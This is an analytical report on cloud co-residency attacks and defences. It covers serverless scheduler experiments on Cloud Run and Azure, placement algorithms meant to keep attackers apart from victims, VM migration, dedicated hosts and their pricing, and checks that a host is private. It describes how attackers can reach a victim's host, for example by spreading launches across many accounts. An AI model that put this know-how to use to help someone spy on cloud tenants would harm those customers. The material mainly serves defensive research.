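| Repeated calls to a function run on the same hosts | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy demand brings in more hosts | Yes, hundreds | Yes, up to four per function |
| A function returns to the same hosts after all its instances have ended | Yes, but less so in Iowa | No |
| Different functions from one account share hosts | Yes | No |
| Functions with similar settings share hosts | No separate effect found | Only functions in the same application |

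Shao and colleagues checked the tests on four simulated schedulers and correctly identified the patterns in each. This was easier than testing a real cloud, because the simulator always identified the host correctly and no other customer's behaviour was hidden from the researchers. The result still shows that the five patterns leave distinguishable traces.

They then simulated attacks on a cluster of 1,000 hosts to see how much an attacker gains from knowing the patterns. One of the schedulers, a research design called PASch, tries to run functions that need the same large software package on the same host, so that the host loads the package only once. An attacker who requested the same package as the victim reached the victim's host almost every time. Some companies make the package easier to identify by publishing which open-source software they use. Attacks that ignored the package rule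 never reached the victim's host, however many functions the attacker created.

Another simulated scheduler imitated Cloud Run's load balancing. Sending more requests to a single attack function improved the attacker's chances only slightly, because instances that were already running could handle most of them. Creating many different functions worked much better, which agrees with the real attack on Cloud Run, where the attacker used six programs. However, the simulation did not give each account its own base hosts, so its success rates don't reliably indicate those on Cloud Run.

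The researchers also ran the four schedulers on a real cluster of 50 servers for several hours at a time. In most of the attacks that just scattered functions, fewer than 10% of the attacker's new instances landed on a server with the victim. Attackers still reached about half of the victim's instances under most of the schedulers with relatively few attack functions, and each instance that missed cost them almost nothing.

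### Azure Functions

Shao and colleagues tested Azure Functions in Microsoft's West US region. They used the Consumption Plan, the cheapest option, which accepts code but not a customer's own containers.

Bursts of calls spread a function across far fewer hosts on Azure than on Cloud Run. Even at about 100 calls a second, Azure never ran one function on more than four hosts. But Azure did not confine an account to particular hosts. When the researchers called a function again after a pause, it started on a completely different set of hosts. A second, identical function from the same account ran on four other hosts. Azure kept functions together only if the customer had bundled them into one application.

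An attacker with only one account could reach new hosts by creating more applications. The researchers created 64 applications with one function each and tried to share a host with a function in a second account. At four hosts per application, they could have reached at most 256 hosts. They reached 230 on average, so the applications rarely shared hosts with each other.

In all five runs, the attacker shared a host with at least one of the victim's instances. All the Azure experiments, including the scheduler tests, cost the attacker less than $25.

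Five successes show that the attack works, but not that it almost always does. If the true success rate were 55%, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. On average, the attacker landed beside 1.8 of the victim's instances. If the victim had one instance on each of four hosts, that would be 45% coverage, lower than every average for the burst attacks on Cloud Run's default containers.

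Because Azure tends to move functions to new hosts after a pause, an attacker who has found a victim once can't expect to find it on the same hosts a week later, as might be possible on Cloud Run. But if the victim's function often stops and restarts, each restart gives an attacker who already occupies hundreds of hosts another chance to share one with it.

### AWS Lambda

None of these experiments ran on AWS Lambda, Amazon's serverless platform, so they do not provide a success rate, coverage figure or cost for it. The results from Google and Microsoft may not apply to Lambda, because the two companies' schedulers differed on several of the five patterns, and this changed the best way to spread an attacker's instances.

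Shao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about Lambda's scheduler, citing earlier work as showing that AWS tends to keep one account's functions on a limited set of hosts. If Lambda does this, an attacker would probably need several accounts, or a way to make Lambda spread instances more widely, as bursts of demand did on Cloud Run.

Studying Lambda would also require a way to recognise its hosts. Lambda runs functions in lightweight VMs using Amazon's Firecracker software. Zhao and colleagues give Firecracker as an example of a system where an attacker could identify hosts by the exact frequency of their timestamp counters. Researchers would still need a contention test to confirm the matches.

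*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* suggests that an attacker on the victim's host may also be able to steal data on AWS and Azure, because the techniques should work on any modern Intel server with a similar cache. Some popular serverless platforms stop a function after 10 to 15 minutes, but a 19-second attack would easily fit within that limit. The paper did not test the attack on AWS, and an attacker there would still have to reach the victim's host first.

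## Placement algorithms meant to keep attackers and victims apart

A provider could make co-residency attacks harder by changing how it assigns virtual machines to hosts, without changing the hardware or the hypervisor. Since 2014, researchers have proposed several placement algorithms that do this. Many of them favour hosts a customer has used before, or place the customer beside others it has already shared a host with, so an attacker who launches a thousand instances from one account keeps sharing hosts with the same few customers. An attacker can get around most of these rules by using many accounts.

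Placement algorithms are also designed to pack VMs tightly, start them quickly and spread each customer's instances over many hosts in case one fails. Each of these goals creates a pattern that attackers can use. Tight packing and fast starts make a VM's location easier to predict, while spreading places an attacker's instances beside as many different neighbours as possible.

### The limits of random placement

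Random placement removes these patterns, but it chooses a host from the whole fleet independently for each launch, and an attacker can launch as many instances as they can afford. After *a* launches in a cloud of N hosts, the expected share of hosts the attacker has landed on is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^a. The table assumes 1,000 hosts and instances that each run for one hour at Varadarajan and colleagues' lowest price of $0.026 an hour.

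| Launches | Share of hosts visited | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | $2.60 |
| 693 | 50% | $18 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $26 |
| 3,000 | 95% | $78 |

Serverless platforms make this worse, because a random scheduler spreads the victim out too. Shao and colleagues assume that every call to a function goes to a random host. If the attacker makes α calls and the victim's function receives β, the expected number of hosts that have run both is

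N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^α] × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^β]

With 1,000 hosts, 1,000 attacker calls and 100 victim calls, this comes to about 60 hosts. It approaches all 1,000 as both call counts grow.

Experimental results matched the formula. When Shao and colleagues simulated 1,000 hosts, their test calls reached 981 of them. On their 50-server cluster, every attack instance landed beside the victim under the random scheduler, a far higher share than scattering functions achieved under the other schedulers. They concluded that fully random scheduling is unsafe.

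That conclusion applies more to functions than to VMs. The cluster was small and calls arrived every two seconds for hours, so the random scheduler had time to run the victim's function on every server. A VM that stays on one host for a month gives the attacker only one host to find. For a customer with such a VM, random placement would still have been safer than EC2's placement in most of the 2015 measurements.

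Choosing hosts uniformly at random would be expensive, because a provider that scattered VMs over its whole fleet would have to keep nearly every server running, many of them almost empty. In *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds Security*, a summary of his work on secure placement, Azar rules out this approach because a provider has other constraints to meet.

### Random choice among a few open hosts

Azar, Kamara and colleagues (2014), in *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds*, looked for a placement rule that is random enough to be unpredictable but still packs VMs reasonably well. They treated placement as a bin-packing problem. VMs arrive one at a time, each needing several resources, such as processor cores and memory, and the provider must fit them into hosts without knowing what will arrive next. The paper adds formal definitions of security to this standard problem, covering both attackers who reach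 all of a customer's VMs and attackers who reach only a fraction.

*Secure virtual machine placement in cloud data centers* (Agarwal and Ta, 2019) describes a rule in which the provider keeps a fixed number of hosts open and sends each new VM to one of them at random. When a host is full, the provider closes it and opens an empty one.

The number of open hosts determines both the security and the cost. While the victim's host is open, each VM the attacker launches has a one-in-N chance of landing on it, where N is the number of open hosts. With 50 open hosts, 20 launches would have about a 33% chance of reaching the victim's host if no host filled up in the meantime. With 1,000 open hosts, the chance falls to 2%, but the provider has to run 1,000 partly empty machines. Once the victim's host closes, the attacker has to wait for a VM there to stop.

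Azar and colleagues combined this rule with cryptography that splits a customer's computation among several VMs, so that an attacker must reach all of them to recover the secrets. If the attacker has a 33% chance of reaching each VM, independently of the others, the chance of reaching all five VMs of a split computation is 0.33^5, or about 0.4%. Extra VMs therefore help protect the customer, although they normally make a customer easier to attack. The customer has to run software designed for splitting and pay for the additional VMs.

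Randomness can also weaken the link between when a VM is launched and where it is placed. Berrima, Nasr and Ben Rajeb (2016), in *Co-location Resistant Strategy with Full Resources Optimization*, proposed holding requests in a queue. According to Agarwal and Ta, the provider starts placing VMs only when the queue is full, and takes requests from it in random order. Hosts stay as full as before, but customers wait longer for their VMs. A large provider could fill a queue quickly, though a short wait would also leave an attacker with less uncertainty.

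### Keeping customers beside familiar neighbours

Another approach is "sticky" placement, which returns a customer's new VMs to hosts that customer has used before. Suppose ten hosts each run one customer's VM and have room for more, and an attacker launches a VM, checks who the neighbour is and shuts the VM down, ten times in a row. Random placement gives the attacker a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of meeting a chosen victim. If the provider always returns an account to the first host it used, the chance is 10%, however many VMs the attacker launches.

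If the attacker instead opens ten accounts and launches one VM from each, every account gets its own random first host, so the chance under the sticky rule is also 65%. The rule does not stop the attack, but it forces the attacker to open a new account for each random host, when otherwise a new launch would be enough.

Stickiness also changes how the risk is spread among victims. Suppose the attacker leaves one VM running while ten victims restart theirs every day. Under random placement, each victim shares a host with the attacker about one day in ten. Under the sticky rule, each victim has a 10% chance of sharing a host with the attacker every day, and otherwise never does. The average exposure is the same. But if stealing a key takes one day, the attacker can expect to steal keys from 65% of the victims within ten days under random placement and only 10% under the sticky rule.

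In *Using virtual machine allocation policies to defend against co-resident attacks*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2015) chose to work on placement because most methods of removing side channels require changes to existing cloud platforms. Their rule divides the hosts into groups and fills one group before opening the next. A customer's new VM goes to a host the customer has used before, if one has room. Otherwise it goes to one of the emptiest hosts in the first group with space.

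This rule is based on which hosts a customer has used before, although the danger comes from the other customers on them. Lindemann (2023), in *How to hide your VM from the big bad wolf?*, points out that the neighbours on a familiar host may all have changed since the customer last used it.

Agarwal and Ta's rule therefore remembers neighbours:

- A new customer's first VM goes to a random running host with enough room.
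- A later VM may join a running host only if the customer has already shared a host with everyone else there. If several hosts qualify, the VM goes to the one with the fewest free cores.
- If no host qualifies, the VM goes to an empty one.

Two customers can therefore share a server for the first time only when one of them launches its first VM. After an attacker's own first launch, it can share a server with new customers only when their first VMs happen to be placed alongside the attacker's.

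Agarwal and Ta derived the expected share of honest customers who never share a host with an attacker. Their full formula is a long sum over all customers, but when there are many customers it is close to

(1 − m)^k / (1 + mk)

In this formula, m is the share of customers who are malicious, and k is the number of other customers that a newcomer meets at first launch. The numerator is the chance that none of those k neighbours is malicious, and the denominator allows for malicious newcomers who arrive later. With m = 10% and k = 2, the formula gives 67.5%, and Agarwal and Ta's exact sum for 100 customers gives 67.4%. The formula does not depend on how many VMs each attacker launches.

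In a test on ten days of real requests to Azure, newcomers met 2.23 other customers on average. The share of customers the rule protected was, on average, about six percentage points higher than predicted.

Lindemann proposed a looser version. It places a VM on the running host with the highest proportion of other customers who have already shared a host with the VM's owner, and starts an empty host only if no running host has room. This packs VMs more tightly, but customers still end up sharing hosts with some customers they haven't shared with before.

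### The rules on one workload

Lindemann simulated these rules on a month of Azure requests from 2019, which covered about 2.7 million VMs and 6,687 customers. In one test, he treated a random 5% of the customers as malicious, without changing when they launched VMs. In the others, he added an outside attacker who launched one VM at a time at regular intervals, either from the same account or from a new account each time. The last three columns show the share of honest customers who never shared a host with an attacker.

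| Rule | Average hosts running | 5% of customers malicious | Attacker with one account | Attacker with a new account per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First host with room | 3,726 | 6% | 69% | 69% |
| Random running host | 4,264 | 8% | 21% | 21% |
| Azar and colleagues, 5% of hosts open | 7,167 | 12% | 26% | 26% |
| Han and colleagues, groups of 5% | 4,154 | 20% | 78% | 27% |
| Han and colleagues, groups of 20% | 6,164 | 92% | 99.8% | 100% |
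| Lindemann | 3,944 | 45% | 97% | 19% |
| Agarwal and Ta | 4,580 | 84% | 100% | 21% |
| No sharing between customers | 5,231 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agarwal and Ta's rule protected everyone from an attacker with one account, but it needed 23% more running hosts than the tightest packing. When the attacker changed accounts, the rule did no better than random placement. Lindemann's own rule and the small-group version of Han's failed in the same way.

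Han's rule with larger groups remained effective even against attackers who changed accounts, but it used more hosts than giving each customer separate ones. Agarwal and Ta call any such rule impractical because separate hosts would be cheaper and completely safe.

The same objection applies to Azar's rule, though these tests put it at somewhat of a disadvantage. Lindemann sized the fleet at one host for every VM running at the busiest moment, as did Agarwal and Ta. In Agarwal and Ta's simulation, the provider had to keep 5% of that fleet open, or about 850 hosts, and keeping fewer open would have packed the VMs better. In these tests, a customer also counted as exposed as soon as one of its VMs shared a host with an attacker's, which ignores any protection from splitting secrets among several VMs.

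Placing each VM on the first host with room protected 69% of customers without tracking anyone. It probably worked because it kept sending the attacker's VMs to the same few hosts, much as EC2 did with the brute-force probes of 2008. It is not a reliable defence, because it protected almost nobody when 5% of customers were malicious.

Lindemann also tested attackers who knew when their target launched. Over the simulated month, they pursued 8,638 targets, using 50 VMs per target in five batches that began when the target launched. Under random placement they reached about 112 targets, or 1.3%, close to the 1.2% that the formula predicts for fifty random draws from 4,264 hosts. Under Agarwal and Ta's rule, an attacker who kept the same account reached a target only once in every ten simulated months.

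But under that rule, the number of targets reached rose to about 62 when the same attacker started launching two minutes before each target, probably because the rule treats a familiar attacker as a safe neighbour. Lindemann warns that all rules of this kind let an attacker who has shared a server with a customer once do so repeatedly. With this rule, an attacker who used a new account for each target reached only about four.

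Protection can also weaken over time. With Han's small groups, almost all new VMs were kept apart from malicious customers at the start of the month, but only about 80% were by the end. A simulation of a few days would not have shown this decline.

Giving customers separate hosts would probably waste more space on many clouds than the table shows. Customers in the Azure data launched about 400 VMs each on average, so the larger customers could fill hosts by themselves. A provider with many customers who each rent one small VM would waste much more space.

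Agarwal and Ta also considered a provider that can guess which customers are malicious, for example from unusual cache activity. It could keep suspects on one set of hosts and everyone else on another. With perfect guesses, every placement rule they tested protected all honest customers and needed almost no extra hosts. But when the provider guesses wrong, it places missed attackers with the honest customers and wrongly suspected customers with the attackers.

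### Double-Dip

Shao and colleagues designed Double-Dip, a sticky placement rule for serverless platforms. A new function instance goes to a host already running something for the same customer, if one has room. Otherwise it goes to the host with the fewest customers.

The simulation compared Double-Dip with an imitation of Google Cloud Run, using 100 hosts, one victim function and between 5 and 50 attacker accounts that each made ten attempts. The two right-hand columns give the chance calculated from the random-placement formula, first with one random draw per account and then with ten.

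| Attacker accounts | Double-Dip | Imitation of Cloud Run | One random draw per account | Ten random draws per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6% | 49.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 78.1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 20 | 20.3% | 100% | 18.2% | 86.6% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 100% | 26.0% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 30.6% | 100% | 39.5% | 99.3% |

With up to 30 accounts, Double-Dip's results are very close to what one random draw per account would give. Each account's other nine attempts gained the attacker almost nothing, which is what a sticky rule should achieve. But the success rate rose with every additional account, and the simulation stopped at 50 accounts.

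The simulation also did not cover an attacker who deliberately fills a host. Each host had room for 1,024 functions, and the simulated attacker made only ten attempts. On a real platform, an attacker could start enough instances to fill the first host, and Double-Dip would then place the next ones on another host with new neighbours. Bursts of demand had much the same effect on Cloud Run.

Shao and colleagues offer a proof that Double-Dip minimizes the overlap between customers. They show only that each placement adds the least overlap given the earlier placements, and a series of such choices can still lead to a poor overall result. Double-Dip is better seen as a sensible rule of thumb that does not guarantee minimal overlap.

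Double-Dip's effect on speed appears to be small. On a cluster of 50 servers, the researchers measured how often a function started on a server that had already run it, which usually makes starting faster. The imitation of Cloud Run did best, followed by Double-Dip and then the open-source scheduler OpenWhisk. With 50 customers and 5,000 requests, the top two differed by only 0.39%. But a start counted as fast even if the server had run the function long ago, whereas real platforms remove idle instances after a few minutes.

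The researchers did not measure what happens when a host fails. Double-Dip puts as many of a customer's instances as possible on one host, so a single failure could stop all of them. A provider would probably want to limit how many of a customer's instances can share a host, as Han's rule allows, but each extra host would give an attacker's account more neighbours.

### Nomad and periodic migration

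All these rules choose a host once and leave the VM there. *Nomad* (Moon, Sekar and Reiter, 2015) assumes that attackers will sometimes land beside victims, and proposes moving running VMs between hosts to limit how long the two stay together.

Nomad divides time into epochs and counts how many recent epochs each pair of customers has spent on the same host. At the start of an epoch, it considers moving a VM into a free space or swapping two VMs. It repeatedly picks the move that most reduces the time customers have spent together, until it has used up a fixed budget of moves. Finding the best set of moves took over a day for 40 machines, but this step-by-step method handled about 1,500 machines in roughly a minute and came close to the best result in small tests.

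The aim is to stop any neighbour from staying long enough to steal a whole secret. Moon and colleagues cite an attack that needed six hours to extract a 457-bit key, or about 1.27 bits a minute. They suggest 30-minute epochs and a record of the last ten epochs. Even a neighbour who stayed for all ten, or five hours, would get only about 381 bits.

This guarantee holds only if the customer replaces the key regularly, because otherwise the attacker can collect more bits over several visits. Even then, 381 bits is 83% of the key, which may be enough to work out the rest, so a cautious provider would need a larger safety margin.

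Secrets also leak faster when several of a customer's VMs hold the same ones. In an example from Moon and colleagues, two victim VMs and three attacker VMs run for three epochs. The worst leak is two epochs' worth of data if the victim's VMs hold different secrets and the attacker's VMs don't pool their findings, but six if the victim's VMs are copies and the attacker's VMs do pool their findings.

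Moving VMs did little harm to performance in tests on a 20-machine cluster. Web servers handled about as many requests as before, though they slowed at times, and data-sorting jobs took about as long. Customers could also exempt VMs that must never pause.

Choosing migrations at random worked much worse than planning them, and Moon and colleagues warn that it can be counterproductive. The underlying problem, Lindemann explains, is that migration shortens each period in which a virtual machine shares a host with an attacker but makes such periods more likely.

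Fast attacks defeat Nomad. By 2015, some attacks could extract a key in two or three minutes. Moon and colleagues estimated that stopping these would take 30-second epochs, which would slow down customers' software and force the provider to manage machines in smaller groups. Even then, the 19-second attack later demonstrated on Cloud Run could finish before the next round of moves. Nomad would be much more useful against slower attacks, such as the recent 15-hour attack on Google's cloud.

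Nomad also assumes that attackers don't work together across accounts. It limits how much each customer can learn from any other, so an attacker with ten accounts gets ten separate allowances. Moon and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that new identities are hard to create, since each requires something like a verified credit card.

### What account limits add

Whether these designs work therefore depends largely on how hard it is to get accounts. If each account effectively gets one randomly chosen host out of 1,000, an attacker needs 693 accounts for an even chance of sharing a host with a given victim, whereas under random placement a single account could get the same chance by launching 693 times.

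Lindemann suggests that providers check customers' identities thoroughly. If the same person signs up twice, the provider could refuse the second account or treat both as one customer when placing VMs. Treating them as one seems better, because many honest companies have several accounts, and grouping those accounts would also make their VMs easier to pack together.

Under random placement, limiting how many instances an account can run at once does little to stop an attacker, who can shut down one batch and launch another. The limit is more useful with a sticky placement rule, because it keeps the attacker from filling one host to get instances placed on the next.

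Launch-rate limits slow down attacks on random placement. If an account could launch only 20 instances a day, 693 launches would take 35 days with one account, or three and a half days with ten. A strict limit would hurt honest customers whose websites need many new servers when traffic suddenly rises. Providers can allow more launches to accounts with a long history, but a patient attacker can build up that history or take over someone else's account.

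The studies of Double-Dip, Nomad and Lindemann's rule did not measure the cost of getting an account past a provider's checks, so it is unclear whether needing 693 accounts would be a serious obstacle. It may not stop an attacker who can buy stolen identities in bulk.

### What providers have disclosed

Providers have published some details of their real schedulers, but mostly about efficiency, as in the papers on LAVA and Coach.

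Microsoft also described Azure's placement system, Protean, in a 2020 paper. Lindemann notes that Protean is much more complex than the rules he simulated, because it covers several zones and makes decisions in several layers. His results therefore compare simple rules on Azure's workload and do not measure how safe Azure itself is. Ishai Menache co-wrote both the Protean paper and Azar's paper on secure placement, so at least one person involved with Azure's scheduler knew of the idea. The shared authorship does not show whether Microsoft adopted it.

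AWS came closest to making a public claim about placement security when it announced safeguards in 2009, but it never said whether they included a change to the placement algorithm. Microsoft's reply to Shao and colleagues was about side channels, not placement.

The one clearly documented policy that separates customers is a paid option. Amazon lets customers rent instances on hosts that no other customer shares.

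Everything else is inference by outsiders, including Xu and colleagues' conclusion that Amazon had changed its placement policy to make co-residency harder. Cloud Run's use of base hosts looks like a sticky rule, but Google may have had another reason, such as simpler management or faster starts. Outsiders can measure such a pattern but cannot tell whether the provider intended it as a defence.

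## Dedicated hosts and limits on what neighbours share

A customer who rents a whole server shares it with no strangers, so no launch strategy can put an attacker there. In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues called this the only foolproof solution. They thought that hiding the network was not enough, and that blocking side channels would work only if the provider had thought of every one. They proposed letting customers request machines that run only their own VMs, or those of accounts they trust, and charging them for any space left empty.

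They also argued that a customer would never have to pay for more than one machine's worth of empty space for each instance type. If a host holds eight small instances, a customer with 20 of them needs three hosts and pays for four empty places. A customer with 801 needs 101 hosts and pays for seven empty places, which adds less than 1% to the bill, but a customer with a single instance pays for eight times the space it uses.

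This limit assumes that the provider keeps the instances tightly packed. Suppose a customer fills 100 hosts with 800 instances and then shuts down half the instances at random. On average, fewer than one of the hosts will be empty, so the provider can free more hosts only by moving running VMs, which EC2 did not appear to do in 2008. At the time, EC2 also put each of an account's instances on a different host. If it had kept that rule, a customer with 20 instances would have needed 20 private servers.

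### What a dedicated server includes

Amazon sells private servers in two forms. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* describes one of them, VMs that run on hardware reserved for a single customer. AWS still chooses the host and may also put the same account's ordinary instances there. A badly protected test server could therefore share a host with the company's main database, and an intruder who broke into the test server would reach that host without having launched a VM.

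AWS introduced the other form, Dedicated Hosts, in 2015. Customers rent the server itself and choose which VMs run on it. They can also have a VM return to the same host after a restart, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Adds Dedicated Host Servers* (2015). Every host has an ID that AWS never reuses for a different physical server, according to its *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts FAQs*. The ID is an official host fingerprint, though customers see it only for their own hosts. A company can share a host among the accounts in its organisation, similar to the 2009 proposal for trusted accounts.

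Security is probably not the main reason people buy dedicated hosts. The FAQs deal at length with software licences, because some companies pay for Windows or database software by the physical core, and Microsoft requires a Windows Server licence to stay on one server for at least 90 days. Single-tenant hardware comes up mainly as a way to meet compliance rules.

AWS also rents bare-metal instances, on which customers can run their own hypervisor or none at all. Google's equivalent of a Dedicated Host is the sole-tenant node, and Microsoft's is Azure Dedicated Host. Microsoft also offers "isolated" VM sizes, which each take up a whole server.

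All these products reserve only the server. Customers still share the data-centre network, remote storage and the systems that start and stop instances. On AWS, the reserved server also contains Amazon's own equipment. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the Nitro Cards, separate boards that plug into the main board but are logically isolated from it.

A dedicated host also isolates its own VMs from each other no better than a shared host does. On a host reserved for their own use, Hertogh and colleagues used one VM to steal the key of their web server in another. A company that runs its clients' code on a dedicated host still risks co-residency attacks by those clients.

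### Filling a server with one instance

A customer can also get a server to itself by renting an instance so large that nothing else fits. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts pricing* lists how many instances of each size a host can hold. An m6i host, for example, has two processors with 64 cores in total and can hold 64 instances of the smallest m6i size or one of the largest.

Renting half a server can be a useful compromise. According to AWS, an instance half the largest size fills one processor on a typical two-processor Intel server and doesn't share its last-level cache with any other instance. Another customer on the second processor could still use split locks to confirm co-residency, but would not share the cache that several key-stealing attacks have used.

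The largest instance size does not always fill a host. An m7g host, for example, has three processors and 192 cores and holds three of the largest m7g instances or three bare-metal ones. A customer who rents a single m7g bare-metal instance may therefore have only a third of what AWS counts as a host.

| What the customer rents on EC2 | What no stranger shares | What strangers may share |
|---|---|---|
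| Ordinary small instance | Its cores and memory pages | Last-level cache, memory system, network |
| Half-size instance on a two-processor Intel server | One processor and its last-level cache | Parts of the memory system, network |
| Largest m6i instance | The host | Network and storage outside the host |
| Dedicated Instance | The host, apart from the same account's other instances | Network and storage outside the host |
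| Dedicated Host | The host, unless the customer shares it | Network and storage outside the host |

### What privacy costs

A small m7i instance with four virtual processors cost $0.2016 an hour in Northern Virginia in June 2026, according to Holori's *AWS m7i.xlarge Price*. The largest m7i cost $9.6768 an hour in April, according to Holori's *AWS m7i.48xlarge Price*. That is exactly 48 times as much, and an m7i host holds 48 of the small instances. A customer who can use a whole server therefore pays nothing extra to avoid sharing it with other customers.

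Dedicated Hosts seem to cost about 10% more than that. In Amazon's Ningxia region, AWS China's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts On-Demand(OD) Instances* lists an m6i host at 47.714 yuan an hour. Cloudchipr's *m6i.metal* lists the bare-metal instance that fills the same host at 43.376 an hour, with a dollar sign, but the amount only makes sense in yuan. The difference is also 10% for the older m6g type. If the surcharge is the same in Virginia, an m7i host costs about $10.64 an hour there.

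AWS charges $2 an hour for each region in which a customer runs Dedicated Instances, plus an hourly price for each instance. The regional fee was once $10, according to Converge Digest. The table shows the hourly cost of running small m7i instances each way. The figures for Dedicated Instances are minimums, because they assume each instance costs no more than an ordinary one.

| Small instances | Shared hosts | Dedicated Instances (at least) | Dedicated Hosts (estimated) |
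|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | $2.20 | $10.64 |
| 10 | $2.02 | $4.02 | $10.64 |
| 48 | $9.68 | $11.68 | $10.64 |
| 49 | $9.88 | $11.88 | $21.29 |
| 4,800 | $968 | $970 | $1,064 |

A customer with one small VM would pay about 11 times the shared price for a Dedicated Instance and 53 times for a Dedicated Host. For a customer with 4,800 small VMs, unused space adds little to the cost, and the surcharge makes up the whole difference. The surcharge of $97 an hour is only 10% of the bill, but it would pay for ten more hosts at ordinary prices, well above the single machine that Ristenpart and colleagues estimated.

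Shao and colleagues priced a small serverless workload at $17 a month on AWS and $33 on Azure, while the cheapest dedicated hosts cost $323 and $444. They concluded that isolation on a dedicated host costs more than ten times as much as the serverless option.

The sums are right, but they assume a tiny workload of 30 million requests a year (the figure for Coca-Cola's vending machines), each using one core for a fifth of a second. That comes to about 139 core-hours a month. The cheapest AWS host can run 16 one-core VMs, or 11,520 core-hours a month, so it would be idle almost 99% of the time.

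Serverless bills grow roughly in proportion to the number of requests, while the price of a host stays the same. With about 19 times as many requests, the two AWS bills would be equal, and the host would still be less than a quarter busy. With more requests than that, the host would be cheaper, as long as the requests arrived fairly evenly.

Shao and colleagues also object that one host cannot handle large bursts of requests. Sixteen cores could answer about 80 of these requests a second, and the vending-machine workload averages one a second, so this customer would probably cope, but a service with sharper peaks would not. A customer who wants to survive a hardware failure also needs a second host, which doubles the bill, and has to manage servers that a serverless platform would have managed for it.

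The comparison therefore combines the price of isolation with the price of reserving capacity that mostly sits idle. It is a fair picture of the costs facing a small serverless customer, who has no cheap way to avoid sharing hardware with strangers. Dedicated Instances would cost even more, since the regional fee alone is $1,440 a month. The comparison has little relevance to a company that already keeps several servers busy.

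### Checking that a host is really private

A customer who pays for a private host still has to trust the provider to keep everyone else off it. *HomeAlone* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2011) reports that NASA and Amazon spent seven months negotiating a contract because they disagreed over NASA's right to inspect the hardware. The paper presents a program, also called HomeAlone, that lets customers check for other customers' VMs on the host from inside their own VMs, without the provider's help. Zhang and colleagues expected it to catch configuration mistakes and cost-cutting more often than attacks.

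It uses a cache side channel for defence. The customer's VMs keep quiet in one part of the cache and listen for anyone else:

1. All the customer's VMs on the host stop using a randomly chosen sixteenth of the cache.
2. One VM fills that part with its own data, waits 30 milliseconds and times how long it takes to read the data back, as Eisenbarth and colleagues later did to steal a key.
3. The VMs repeat the measurement 25 times, choosing a VM at random each time and pausing for one to five seconds in between.

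The main difficulty was Dom0, which also used the cache, especially when the customer's own VMs were handling network traffic. The VMs also moved between cores, and not all cores shared a cache. As a result, a single measurement detected another customer's VM at most 6.5% of the time with the false alarm rate set at 1%.

Zhang and colleagues first took 20,000 measurements on a host with no strangers' VMs to learn which timings were normal at each level of traffic. HomeAlone then raised an alarm if too few of the 25 measurements fell within the normal ranges. The researchers tested it on a four-core machine with four of the customer's VMs and one stranger's. The false alarm rate was about 1% per check.

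| What the stranger's VM was doing | Share of checks that detected it |
|---|---|
| Running one of seven test programs on one core | 84–100% |
| Running one of the same programs on two cores | 90–100% |
| Nothing (Windows 7) | 70% |
| Nothing (Linux) | Almost 15% |
| Spying constantly on the whole monitored part of the cache | 85% |
| Spying constantly on an eighth of that part | 20% |

A spy could also hide by measuring less often, but would then learn less. The test programs ran 0.5% to 4.6% slower during checking.

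With a 1% false alarm rate, a large customer checking 1,000 private hosts once would still get about ten false alarms. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a customer who runs the check ten times and acts only on five or more alarms would catch even the hardest-to-detect of the seven programs more than 99.8% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about one in 40 million. This assumes that the ten checks are independent, which is optimistic for checks on the same host. On the same assumption, reliably catching an idle Linux VM would take around a hundred checks, or about two hours.

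HomeAlone would need rebuilding to work on a current EC2 host. Its test machine had level 2 caches that each served two cores, but almost no EC2 instance now shares a level 2 cache with another instance. A new version would have to monitor the last-level cache, and it would miss another customer's VM running on the server's other processor. HomeAlone also needed a modified operating system and a hypervisor that let VMs read and rearrange their real memory addresses. Most customers who buy a private host today will have to trust the provider that it is private, because they can't check it themselves.

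### Sharing a host without sharing a core

Most customers will stay on shared hosts, where their protection depends on how little they share with their neighbours. In an example from AWS, Amazon's Nitro hypervisor reserves eight physical cores, each running two threads, for a medium-sized instance with 16 virtual processors. Even the smallest instances get at least one whole core, so two customers never use the two threads of a core at the same time.

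This prevents some of the easiest attacks. The keystroke-timing attack that Ristenpart and colleagues built in 2009 needed the attacker and the victim to take turns on one core. They estimated that this would happen on EC2 about a quarter of the time, but it would never happen on an ordinary instance today.

Nitro also never merges identical memory pages from different instances. Some hypervisors merge them to save memory, but this lets an attacker share a page with a victim and use timing to detect when the victim accesses it. Nitro handles network and disk traffic on separate hardware, so this data no longer passes through caches that customers share, as it did when Dom0 ran on the main processor.

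AWS allows two exceptions. On the old A1 instance type, the level 2 cache is also the last-level cache, and different customers' instances share it. The other exception is burstable instances, which can take turns on a core. AWS says it clears the core at each switch and may also move these instances between cores, which makes an attack harder. A customer who wants cheap burstable VMs without sharing hardware with other customers can rent a dedicated host for them. Such a host holds up to four times as many instances as a comparable ordinary host.

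AWS concludes that its design provides "very strong mitigations against the possibility of practical side-channel attacks". It argues mainly that most attacks on processors have relied on sharing a core or have targeted level 1 caches, which its instances never share.

This doesn't cover the last-level cache. AWS acknowledges that some instance sizes share parts of it, though not at the same moment. But an attack doesn't require simultaneous use. Eisenbarth and colleagues stole an RSA key on EC2 from traces the victim had left in the cache, and the later attack on Google Cloud Run also recovered secrets without sharing a core with its victim.

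Both attacks worked against outdated encryption software, so AWS can reasonably argue that they would seldom succeed against a customer who keeps software up to date. Its claim to have removed the shared access such attacks require is less convincing. Worried customers can work out whether they share a last-level cache, because Nitro shows each instance the real layout of its processor.

AWS has since added stronger evidence for other parts of the design. In a presentation, AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group that supported its claims about Nitro's security. The presentation also describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, whose isolation of VMs AWS has verified mathematically. Such a proof can rule out software errors that would let one VM read another's memory, but timing leaks through a shared cache come from the hardware and would normally need a separate proof.

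Google and Microsoft have been less specific. Their replies to the researchers who attacked their serverless platforms leave unclear whether different customers' containers share a last-level cache there.

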